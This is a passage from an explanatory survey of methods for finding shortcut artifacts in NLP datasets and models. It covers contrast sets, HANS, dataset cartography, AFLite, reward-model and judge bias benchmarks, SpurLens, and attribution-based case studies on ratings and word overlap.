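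Editors also differ in what they change. Two workers revised each review, and Kaushik and colleagues compared the positions each had changed. On average, both workers had changed 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. This overlap fell from 41.6% for the shortest reviews to 16.2% for the longest. The final dataset contains only one of the two revisions, so it tests a model on one person's way of reversing each review's sentiment.

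*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that small edits, whether made by people or programs, tend to produce simplistic changes. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding such edits to the training data helped no more than adding a similar amount of ordinary data. The improvement went along with a greater variety of word sequences. Training on the edits could also make models less robust on difficult examples, but the paper still recommends expert edits for testing.

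### CheckList: stating what should happen to the prediction

CheckList, a testing framework that Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, classifies edits by their expected effect on the prediction. An invariance test makes a change that should have no effect, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about an airline. A directional test makes a change that should move the prediction in a certain direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "I wanted my money back" to a film review should not raise a classifier's confidence that the review is positive.

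Neither test requires the correct label of the original text, so testers can run both on large amounts of unlabelled data. But they must be right about the effect an edit should have, which differs between words such as "soundtrack" and "not".

### Patterns that come from the test set's makers

Writing examples by template can replace one artifact with another. McCoy and colleagues found this when they added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but withheld some of the templates. One withheld template paired a passive premise with a hypothesis it implies, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The training data still contained passive premises that did not imply the hypothesis. BERT trained on MNLI alone labelled every example from the withheld template correctly, but BERT trained with the added examples got them all wrong. It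 had probably learned that a passive premise means "not implied".

Human writers have habits too. Gardner and colleagues cite a 2019 study of annotator bias by Mor Geva, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant, and list the writing styles of small groups of annotators among the sources of gaps in datasets. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, a small network trained on revised reviews scored 89.1% on revised reviews but only 62.5% on the originals. The workers' habits may therefore have left clues in the revisions, although 518 people contributed to the final datasets.

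Recent test sets have the same problem. *UNMASK* searches for surface patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences between responses from language models. In one part, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length, formatting or other features that are not words. In the part on safety, apologetic refusals always had the same label, so a model could get some of these items right from the tone alone. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the test, which could mean either that this part has no surface patterns or that the search couldn't express them.

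### Test sets for reward models and model judges

Reward models score a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train it. Model judges are language models that grade or compare responses. Either may favour long, well-formatted or confident answers, and a language model trained on those scores can learn to write such answers without becoming more accurate.

People now write only part of the difficult examples for these models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes *RM-Bench*, a 2025 test set in which the incorrect responses to general questions are GPT-4o's responses with factual errors inserted. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to add invented citations to wrong answers but not to correct ones.

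*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which involves people more closely. It has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, in 13 categories. Of these, 784 pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good responses, working from existing legal test sets and examples that language models had written. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good response to contain one particular flaw, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the same length and structure. Three law students reviewed every pair under a lawyer's supervision. The flawed responses are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so a preference for length can't explain much of a model's choice between them. The other 419 pairs come from an earlier test set.

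Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters. The models scored the good response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The largest model did worse overall than two smaller ones. Some categories had much worse results than the average. When the flawed response had its caveats removed, one model with an average of 74.2% scored the good response higher only 21.4% of the time. That category has only about 70 test pairs, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way, but the result is still far below chance.

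A model may prefer the response without caveats because it favours confident writing, or because it hasn't learned that the law requires the caveat. A single pair in RewardHackBench can't separate these explanations, because the rewrite changes tone and quality together. But a score well below chance favours the first explanation, since ignorance alone should produce a score closer to chance.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) base JudgeBiasBench on this distinction. They define a judgment error as a mistake about quality, and a judgment bias as a change in verdict caused by something irrelevant to quality. For each of 12 biases, they take 500 pairs of responses that people have ranked. For seven of the biases, including length, formatting and assertiveness, Gemini-2.0-Flash removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. For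 the others, they change the order of the responses, add a sentence about what most people prefer, insert a phrase that suggests second thoughts, or put a statement of gender or race before the better response.

Rewriting can accidentally make the worse response the better one. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, to compare the rewritten pairs again, and keep a pair only if the model's ranking matches the original human ranking. This filter removed about a third of the pairs it checked. Because the filter is itself a model judge, it may also discard valid pairs that it misjudges. If other judges share its weaknesses, the remaining pairs will make them look more robust than they are.

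The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

BSR = (verdicts right before the change and wrong after it) / (verdicts right before the change)

BSR counts only the pairs that a judge first got right, which excludes many failures of knowledge. It is useful because it can distinguish models with similar accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B have accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% on the original pairs, but their BSRs are 23.3% and 11.4%. Similarly, the two invented film review classifiers differed clearly only on the counter-evidence examples.

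Among the 18 judges, the overall BSR ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model trained specifically to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still fairly sensitive to attractive formatting, where its BSR was 22.1%. The judges all date from 2025 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

A judge that is unsure about a pair may change its verdict after any rewording, so a BSR of 10% does not mean that bias changed 10% of the verdicts. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 right verdicts became wrong after the changes, but 291 wrong ones became right, so its accuracy over all 4,504 pairs fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, a much stronger sign of bias. For the Skywork model above, they were 288 and 243, and the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

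### Patterns missing from the list

HANS gives good evidence about word overlap because McCoy and colleagues specified the pattern before they tested the models. If a model fails in the predicted way on plain, correctly labelled examples, and people don't, the model probably relies on the pattern or on something closely tied to it. A good score is less informative because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near a test item but can't confirm that it is right there, since nobody can write every possible variation.

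A judge could therefore show none of the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench and still favour, for example, responses that begin by restating the question. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces PreferenceHack, which has 920 evaluation examples for each of its six parts, but these also test for biases that researchers already know. More examples of the same biases would make the scores more precise but would not test for other biases.

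He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, similarly criticize methods that explain reward models with a fixed list of attributes, since a model may have preferences that the list omits. *BiasScope* (2026) finds that studies of model judges focus mainly on known biases, and uses language models to search for others. It also uses this search to build JudgeBench-Pro, a harder test set on which even strong judges made many errors.

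## Difficult examples selected by model failure

One can select difficult examples instead of writing them, by taking a large labelled dataset and keeping the examples that a model gets wrong. If the model relies on an artifact, its errors should include counter-evidence examples for that artifact, even if nobody has identified it. The errors will also include examples that are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled.

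### Keeping what a partial-input model gets wrong

A classifier can often label an inference pair from clues in the hypothesis alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used such a classifier to select examples:

1. Train a simple classifier on the hypotheses and labels of the training set, without the premises.
2. Apply it to the test set.
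3. Call the examples it gets right "Easy" and the others "Hard".
4. Train an ordinary model on complete pairs and compare its accuracy on the two subsets.

Their classifier only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs and 53.9% of MNLI's in-domain test pairs correctly, whereas always choosing the most common label gives about 35%. The words "nobody" and "no" were clues to contradiction, and "animal" and "outdoors" were clues to entailment. The entailment clues may come from an example in the instructions for SNLI's annotators, which turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors".

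Three of the best inference models of the time did much worse on the Hard pairs (accuracy in percent):

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MNLI, all | MNLI, Easy | MNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs may overstate this reliance, because some Easy pairs would also be easier for a model that compares the two sentences properly. For example, a dog is an animal, so "animal" in the hypothesis is a fair sign of entailment when the premise mentions a dog.

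The Hard subset has artifacts too. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in neutral and entailed pairs, where it becomes a clue to those labels. Similarly, if a classifier labeled every film review containing "soundtrack" as positive, every review with that word in the Hard subset would be negative. A model that had learned to answer "negative" whenever it finds "soundtrack" would get all of them right.

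The method also depends on which part of the input one hides. A hypothesis-only classifier can't detect word overlap between the two sentences because it sees only one of them, and a film review has no obvious part to hide. Where the method applies, it remains useful for newer data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on pairs written by language models. Classifiers trained on such pairs did much better on other language models' pairs than on SNLI, which suggests that the language models' writing has patterns in common.

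### Ranking by training dynamics

Dataset cartography doesn't hide anything. It records how a model's predictions for each training example change during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compute two numbers for an example x with label y after training for E epochs (passes through the data):

confidence: μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(y | x)

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(y | x) − μ)²]

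Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the dataset's label at the end of epoch e. Confidence is the average of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. These are three invented examples with five epochs each:

| Probability of the label after each epoch | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
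| 0.20, 0.80, 0.30, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

The method takes about as much compute as training the model once. Swayamdipta and colleagues applied it to four datasets with RoBERTa-large and found that most examples in each were easy to learn. Both numbers were fairly stable across random starting points, with correlations of at least 0.75 on one dataset. But an example can move to another region when a different type of model is used.

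Counter-evidence examples could end up in either of the other two regions. A model that has learned to associate "soundtrack" with praise will assign a low probability to the label of a negative review that mentions one, and may memorise the exception later. But many hard-to-learn examples have the wrong label. WinoGrande, one of the four datasets, consists of sentences with a gap and two possible fillers. One sentence says that Jason, unlike Joel, got into a deep financial hole because ___ managed their fortune poorly. The dataset gives the answer as Joel, but it should be Jason.

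To measure how common such errors are, Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training examples and retrained the model. Confidence fell on the flipped examples, so they trained a simple detector that uses confidence alone. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample of pairs without seeing the original labels or which pairs the detector had flagged. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs in the sample mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

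### Adversarial filtering

AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, removes easy examples in several rounds. Earlier adversarial filtering trained a new model in each round, which is expensive with a model like BERT. AFLite instead uses a trained model once to turn every example into a vector, and then trains only linear classifiers on the vectors. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) sets out the procedure in general form:

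1. Train many linear classifiers, each on a different random part of the data.
2. Let each classifier predict the labels of the examples it wasn't trained on.
3. Calculate each example's predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the total number of predictions.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
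5. Repeat with the remaining examples until the dataset has reached the target size or too few examples reach the threshold.

WinoGrande's makers trained RoBERTa on about 6,000 examples, discarded those examples, and used the model to produce vectors for the other 47,000. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to questions about the order of events. It used 20 classifiers and removed the examples that they got right more than 80% of the time.

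AFLite may remove examples that contain no artifacts. It is based on the assumption that a linear classifier is too simple to do the task, so its correct answers must come from artifacts. But the classifier's input vectors come from a model that has already learned something about the task. If that model has learned what negation means, a linear classifier may be able to read the answer from the vector, and AFLite will then remove the example just as it would remove one with a telltale word. The remaining examples are difficult for that model, but not necessarily because they lack artifacts.

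### People who write until a model fails

Filtering can only return examples already in the dataset. Just five of the 2,000 invented film reviews are counter-evidence examples for "soundtrack", so a perfect filter would find five. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people instead wrote new examples while a model answered them. The writers learned immediately whether the model was right, and had an incentive to write examples it got wrong. The researchers collected three rounds of increasing difficulty, using BERT and then RoBERTa models. After each round, they trained a new model and set aside a new test set.

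Contrast sets and HANS come with a description of what each edit or template tests, but an example that fooled a model does not. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) labelled by hand the kinds of inference required by each example in the development sets of all three rounds. Deriving a candidate artifact from such a collection requires similar work.

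### Bias-amplified splits and clusters

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) divide both the training data and the test data into "biased" examples, which a model can solve with the dataset's usual patterns, and "anti-biased" examples, which go against those patterns. They then train a model only on the biased training examples and test it on the anti-biased test examples.

They compare three ways of making the division. One treats the hardest-to-learn examples in dataset cartography as anti-biased. Another does the same with a model that sees only part of the input. The third, which they call minority examples, uses clusters:

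1. Use a trained model to turn each training example into a vector.
2. Group the vectors into ten clusters of similar examples.
3. Find the most common label in each cluster and treat examples with other labels as anti-biased.
4. Assign each test example to the cluster of its nearest training example, and treat it as anti-biased if its label differs from that cluster's most common one.

If the reviews that mention a soundtrack formed a cluster, the five negative ones would be its minority examples. Ordinary clustering tends to group examples with the same label, which would leave few minority examples, so Reif and Schwartz used DeepCluster, which mixes the labels more. On the two harder datasets they tested, they counted only examples with the rarest label in each cluster as anti-biased, because the original rule marked over 40% of the training data as anti-biased.

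These are the accuracies of RoBERTa-large, in percent, on MNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs that a model must classify as duplicates or not:

| Test examples | MNLI, trained on all | MNLI, trained on biased | QQP, trained on all | QQP, trained on biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation set | 90.4 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 88.3 |
| Anti-biased, cartography | 59.9 | 51.7 | 59.4 | 49.0 |
| Anti-biased, partial input | 79.7 | 68.2 | 78.6 | 60.3 |
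| Anti-biased, minority examples | 71.9 | 50.5 | 73.5 | 31.3 |

The biased training sets contained 79% of MNLI and 82% of QQP. Training on random subsets of the same size changed the results by less than two points, so having less data doesn't explain the drops. The 31.3% result is below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so the model had apparently learned patterns that lead to the wrong answer on these pairs, rather than just failing to learn useful ones.

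HANS provides a check on the clusters. On the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, RoBERTa-large got 56.5% right after training on all of MNLI, 55.7% after training on a random subset, and 2.9% after training without the minority examples. The clustering method used no information about word overlap, but the examples it removed must have included much of the evidence against that shortcut.

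Accuracy after biased training doesn't show how a normally trained model would perform, because removing the minority examples strengthens the artifacts that the model learns. To debug an existing model, one would evaluate it on the anti-biased test examples without changing its training. Reif and Schwartz note that these examples made up only 13–21% of the original test sets, so a small test set may contain too few.

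### Finding slices and visual cues in image models

Slice discovery also groups examples by clustering or a similar method, but it looks for groups with high error rates, called slices, and tries to describe what the examples in each have in common. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) summarises several versions for images. Domino (2022) finds slices using vectors that represent images and text in the same space, but it requires extra annotations for each image. Another method clusters a model's failures, captions them automatically, and generates new images to refine the description.

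SpurLens itself starts from possible cues instead of clusters. It tests multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, and requires only their answers:

1. Ask GPT-4 for 32 objects or background elements that often appear with a target object, such as a road with a fire hydrant. Filter out those that are part of the target or hard to detect.
2. Use an object detector to score each image for each cue.
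3. Take the K images with the highest scores for a cue and the K with the lowest, where K is 50 or 100.
4. Ask the model in three different wordings whether the target object is in each image.
5. Subtract the share of "yes" answers without the cue from the share with it, and select the cue with the largest gap.

If all the images contain the target, the gap shows how much recognition depends on the cue. Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of images of unusual places such as warehouses. If none of the images contain the target, the gap shows how often the cue leads the model to report an object that isn't there.

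Hosseini and colleagues tested five models. These are their average results for two of them, in percent, on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and on 100 classes from ImageNet:

| Model and images | Target present, with cue | Target present, without cue | Target absent, with cue | Target absent, without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, COCO | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ImageNet | 95.7 | 83.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
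| Qwen3.5-9B, COCO | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ImageNet | 97.0 | 83.3 | 18.8 | 1.9 |

SpurLens probably overestimates the gaps because it selects the largest one for each class. If a model recognises an object in 90% of images whether or not a cue is present, the difference between two random sets of 50 images has a standard error of about 6 points. The largest of 20 such differences would average about 11 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues report that the gaps are statistically significant compared with a random baseline, but this comparison doesn't correct the overestimate. Choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring the gap on the other half could correct it.

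The images with and without a cue may also differ in other ways. For example, a hydrant in a warehouse may be partly hidden or unusually small. One experiment reduces this problem by removing the parts of the image that show the target object before the model processes them. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of COCO images with a strong cue and 15.1% of those without. The altered images are unlike normal training data, which probably raises both figures, but the difference still suggests that the cue has an effect.

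People agreed with the object detector about whether a cue was present 93% of the time in a sample from COCO and 90% of the time in one from ImageNet. SpurLens is limited mainly by its list of cues, since it can't find a cue that GPT-4 doesn't suggest, and its filter excludes things like sunlight because the detector can't locate them.

### Searching for a reward model's failures

A reward model's training data may contain no response that exposes a particular fault. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) therefore generate good responses that the reward model scores low and bad responses that it scores high.

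To produce a good response with a low score, they start with a language model trained to give preferred responses. At each step, it proposes its k most probable next tokens. The search then chooses the token t with the lowest value of

r(x, y, t) − α log π(t | x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response so far, r is the reward model's score with t added, and π is the probability that the language model gives t. The weight α controls how much the search favours probable tokens, which keeps the text fluent. The paper prints a plus sign before α, but with a positive α that would favour improbable tokens, contrary to its stated purpose. For bad responses with high scores, the search uses a language model trained on reversed preferences and maximises the score instead.

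A generated response counts as a failure if it reverses the order of an original pair, for example if a new good response scores lower than the original bad one. The new response must actually be good, and this requirement is the method's weak point, because a search for low-scoring responses can find ones that are bad. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the generated responses still belonged to the intended class.

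The researchers tested reward models based on Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on 512 test examples from each of two datasets about helpfulness and safety. The search was better at finding good responses with low scores than random changes or prompting a language model to change a named attribute, but it had no clear advantage in finding bad responses with high scores. Adding corrected pairs to the training data made the reward models more robust on average to longer, repetitive and misspelled text, but slightly less robust to capital letters.

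The search doesn't need a list of attributes. However, as Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge, it finds failures but doesn't explain them, so somebody still has to analyse the responses to find out what they have in common.

### Wrong labels among the failures

A model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled example appears to fail, so selecting failures also selects bad labels. In a set of 1,000 examples with two possible labels, 30 of which are mislabelled, a model that finds the true answer 95% of the time will fail on about 49 correctly labelled examples and appear to fail on about 29 mislabelled ones. The share of wrong labels rises from 3% in the whole set to 37% among the apparent failures. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the share is 75%.

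Selecting examples by model failure also favors ambiguous ones. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that AFLite keeps a disproportionate number of examples on which annotators disagree. They point out that people may reasonably read a sentence in different ways, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean a label is wrong. But when annotators disagree, simple accuracy can be misleading.

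Careful screening in advance doesn't solve the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each of which asks a model to fix a bug in existing software. A fix counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. To create the set, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removed the flawed ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one.

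The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a specific function name that isn't in the description. In 26, they checked for features that weren't in the description, and 7 had other faults. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so the best model failed about 95 of the 500 problems, only slightly more than the 82 that the audit found to be flawed.

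These tests are not labels in the usual sense, and OpenAI wasn't looking for artifacts. It also didn't audit the other 362 problems, so the audit doesn't show how many of those are flawed. But it does show that most of the difficult examples in a carefully screened dataset can be faulty.

The remedy is for people to recheck the selected examples without seeing the label or the model's answer. This can take little work for inference pairs, as Swayamdipta and colleagues showed by relabelling a small sample, but it takes a lot of work for programming problems. OpenAI's audit required at least 828 expert reviews, and another team verified each reported fault.

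### Sets chosen against one model

Keeping only the test examples that one model gets wrong can make that model look worse than an equally accurate one. For example, if two models each get 900 of 1,000 examples right and their errors are independent, the first model scores 0% on the 100 examples it gets wrong, while the second scores about 90%. Real models share many errors, so the difference would be smaller. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that such a test set encourages researchers to build models that make different errors instead of fewer.

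Phang and colleagues tested this by running AFLite with 18 different models on four datasets. They used it only to filter validation examples, and the first round often removed more than half of them. With one of the strongest models as the filter, no model scored above 45% on what remained of MNLI, although most had scored 80–90% on the full validation set. Models did particularly badly if they were based on the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking of the models also changed with the filter. On the two inference datasets, all scores fell between about 35% and 45% with the strongest filters, so a few examples could change a model's rank.

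Unfairness matters less when the aim is to debug a single model, because that model's errors are what one wants to examine. But a set chosen against one model may contain little evidence about another model's artifacts. Bowman and Dahl also warn that filtering can remove all the examples that test language skills the selecting model has already mastered. The set would then not reveal whether a later model lacks one of those skills.

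The strongest available model may not be the best choice for finding artifacts. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets when stronger models did the filtering. One explanation they offer is that weak models rely on simple shortcuts, so filtering with a weak model keeps the examples that contradict those shortcuts. A stronger model may get these examples right, and AFLite then removes them.

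Using several selecting models reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the result depends on the rule for combining their errors. In the example with 30 wrong labels, suppose three models are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors. Keeping only the examples that all three get wrong would leave about 26 mislabelled examples and almost no correctly labelled ones. Keeping every example that at least one model gets wrong would leave about 168, of which 30, or 18%, are mislabelled. That share is half of what a single model gives, but the rule requires training three models and checking about twice as many examples. Real models make similar errors, so the two rules would differ less in practice.

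### Sets that age

An example that BERT got wrong in 2019 may be easy for a later model. HANS has also become easier, since RoBERTa-large does much better than BERT on the pairs where word overlap is misleading. As models improve, they get more of the correctly labelled examples in a difficult set right, so mislabelled examples make up a larger share of the remaining errors and those errors become less informative.

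Small differences also become harder to measure. Bowman and Dahl calculate that an improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as one from 80% to 81%, but detecting it reliably takes about a hundred times as many test examples.

Public test sets also become less reliable over time because their contents end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three recent models about SWE-bench Verified, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description omitted. When problems are flawed in this way, a correct answer may be more reason to suspect contamination than a failure is.

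Researchers can repeat the selection with a newer model. This is cheap for AFLite and dataset cartography if they can train the model themselves, but the usual versions of these methods don't work for a commercial model that gives users only its answers. SpurLens works for such a model. Another round of Adversarial NLI would require hiring writers again, and they would probably need more attempts to fool a stronger model.

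### A matched easy set

Low accuracy on a difficult set doesn't show why the model fails. For comparison, a matched easy set contains examples of the same kind in which the suspected pattern leads to the correct answer. *HypoNLI* (2020) divides inference test sets in this way. In its easy subsets, the label agrees with a pattern in the hypothesis, and in its hard subsets, the label contradicts that pattern. A model that ignores the pattern should do about equally well on both if they are otherwise equally difficult.

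That condition is hard to meet with examples selected by failure. Gururangan and colleagues' Easy and Hard subsets differ in their clues, but probably also in how many labels are wrong and how complicated the sentences are. Researchers should therefore relabel both sets and, where possible, match them on features such as length, topic and label. This at least doubles the number of examples to check, and rare counter-evidence examples may have no good match.

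Matching also requires a named pattern, so somebody must first study the failures and propose a candidate artifact.

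## Case studies: from attribution scores to a suspected artifact

Attribution methods can produce too many scores to read, even for one wrong prediction. For a film review of 200 tokens and a model trained on 5,000 reviews, feature attribution gives 200 scores and instance attribution gives 5,000. Training-feature attribution (TFA) gives a score for every token in every training review. An investigator has to condense these scores before naming a candidate artifact, such as reliance on ratings.

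### Three ways to condense the scores

To make their heatmaps, token lists and word-count classifiers, Pezeshkpour and colleagues first rank the training examples by their influence on one test prediction, then use both the top and the bottom of the ranking. The bottom can reveal the same pattern as the top. For example, if a model relies on ratings, a negative training review that ends in "8/10" will push the model away from a positive prediction for a test review with the same score.

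A person reading a heatmap has to notice what the coloured words have in common. One influential pair in the 2022 paper has the premise "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis "Red oak yeah". The heatmap might colour "red" and "oak" in this pair, but it would colour other words in the next. The coloured words share only the fact that they occur in both the premise and the hypothesis.

A token list counts the highest-scoring token from each of these examples. With 5,000 training reviews and 10% from each end of the ranking, the list draws on 1,000 reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues combine the lists for many test examples by pooling the rankings instead of the raw scores, so they don't need to choose a score threshold.

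The word-count classifier is a logistic regression that compares the two ends of the ranking. A word like "the" gets little weight if it is equally common at both ends, but it could easily rank high in a plain count. The classifier ignores word order and can't represent a pattern such as overlap between two sentences.

### Ratings in film reviews

Ross and colleagues had suggested that sentiment classifiers rely on ratings in the review text, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues used these ratings to compare methods. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Edits to the ratings had confirmed that the model used them. Each method produced its top five tokens for each test review, and the researchers counted a hit if these included a number from 1 to 10.

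They used two kinds of instance attribution. Relative influence is a variant of the influence function that reduces the advantage of training examples that affect every prediction. The alternative was the distance between embeddings. The table also gives their results for word overlap on HANS, all in percent:

| Method | IMDB: number among the top five tokens | HANS: top training token in both sentences |
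|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 16.7 |
| Gradients | 64 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 78 | – |
| Relative influence alone | 0 | 32.0 |
| Distance + gradients | 84 | 71.6 |
| Distance + integrated gradients | 53 | 80.9 |
| Distance + word-count classifier | 99 | – |
| Relative influence + gradients | 98 | 37.9 |
| Relative influence + integrated gradients | 78 | 39.5 |
| Relative influence + word-count classifier | 48 | – |

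The 0% for relative influence alone partly reflects how the token list was made. Instance attribution doesn't score tokens, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues made the list by giving every token in an influential review the same weight. The most common English words will dominate such a list, whatever the reviews have in common. The result therefore doesn't show whether a person who read the influential reviews would notice the ratings, although the user study in the same paper suggests that people find such patterns hard to spot.

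The best TFA variants did better than feature attribution, but the choice of variant mattered a lot. Integrated gradients did better than plain gradients when used alone, but worse in both combinations on IMDB. The word-count classifier had the best result of all with embedding distance and the worst TFA result with relative influence. Someone looking for an unknown artifact wouldn't know which combination to trust. The sample was also only 100 reviews, so a rate of 78% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

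More importantly, these rates don't measure how often someone would discover the artifact without already suspecting it, because every test review contained it. Suppose only one review in ten had a rating, as might happen in an ordinary validation set. If integrated gradients still found 78% of them, a number would be among the top five tokens for about 8% of the reviews, and any particular number for less than 1% on average. Words like "great" would probably come up much more often. TFA could in principle point to ratings even for a test review without one, but the experiment had no such reviews. The hit rule was also based on finding numbers, which a person who didn't suspect ratings would have no reason to look for.

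Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared these results with two ways of ranking words from the training data alone. Pointwise mutual information ranked one number among its top five words. The z-statistic from the competency argument had none in its top five, but its top ten included ratings. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to these rankings, which did not use a validation set full of ratings. Someone reading the z-statistic's top ten words would have found the ratings without using a model, but would not have known whether a model relied on them.

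### Word overlap, with and without a prior hypothesis

To study word overlap, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 10,000 MNLI pairs, sampled 1,000 HANS pairs with complete overlap, and examined those the model wrongly labelled "implied". Feature attribution is little use on these pairs because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, so any highlighted word would fit the pattern. In the training pairs, some words appear in only one sentence, so the researchers measured how often the top-scoring token in a training pair appeared in both.

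The best rate was 80.9%, for embedding distance with integrated gradients. Much of this may come from which pairs the method retrieved. A HANS pair's embedding is likely to be close to those of other pairs with heavy word overlap, and in such pairs even a random token will often lie in both sentences. For relative influence, one can roughly separate the effect of retrieval from that of feature attribution. If the figure for relative influence alone again weights all tokens equally, a random token from an influential pair lies in both sentences 32.0% of the time, and adding feature attribution raises this only to 37.9% or 39.5%. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give no such figure for embedding distance alone. The test also didn't require anyone to name the pattern from a heatmap, since the researchers defined the measure with word overlap in mind.

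Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov had tested the same artifact two years earlier, in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*. They assumed that if a model uses word overlap for a prediction, its most influential training examples for that prediction should also have a lot of overlap. Some of these examples did overlap heavily. For a HANS pair about a manager and a secretary, one of the most supportive training pairs was "Inverse price caps" and "Inward caps on price".

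The first experiment tested whether influence scores reflect how training examples affect BERT's predictions. Removing the 10% of MNLI training examples with the most positive scores and retraining lowered the model's confidence in its original predictions by 11.6% on average. Removing a random 10% changed it by only 0.1%.

To measure the pattern, they took each training example's influence score in standard deviations from the mean, and its overlap rate, and fitted a quadratic curve to the overlap. A positive quadratic coefficient means that overlap rises towards both ends of the influence ranking. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 0.0033 adds about 0.33 to the expected overlap at ten standard deviations from the mean. Scoring 10,000 training pairs for one test pair took about ten minutes, and they used 30 HANS pairs and 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. These are the average coefficients,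 multiplied by 1,000:

| Test pairs | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, predicted "implied" | 3.28 | – |
| HANS, predicted "not implied" | 3.30 | – |
| Ordinary MNLI | 0.65 | – |
| HANS, original pairs in the negation test | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

For the negation test, Han and colleagues took HANS pairs where the premise implies the hypothesis and added "not" to the hypothesis. Overlap then became much less typical of the influential training examples, and negation became slightly more typical. They conclude that the two artifacts compete.

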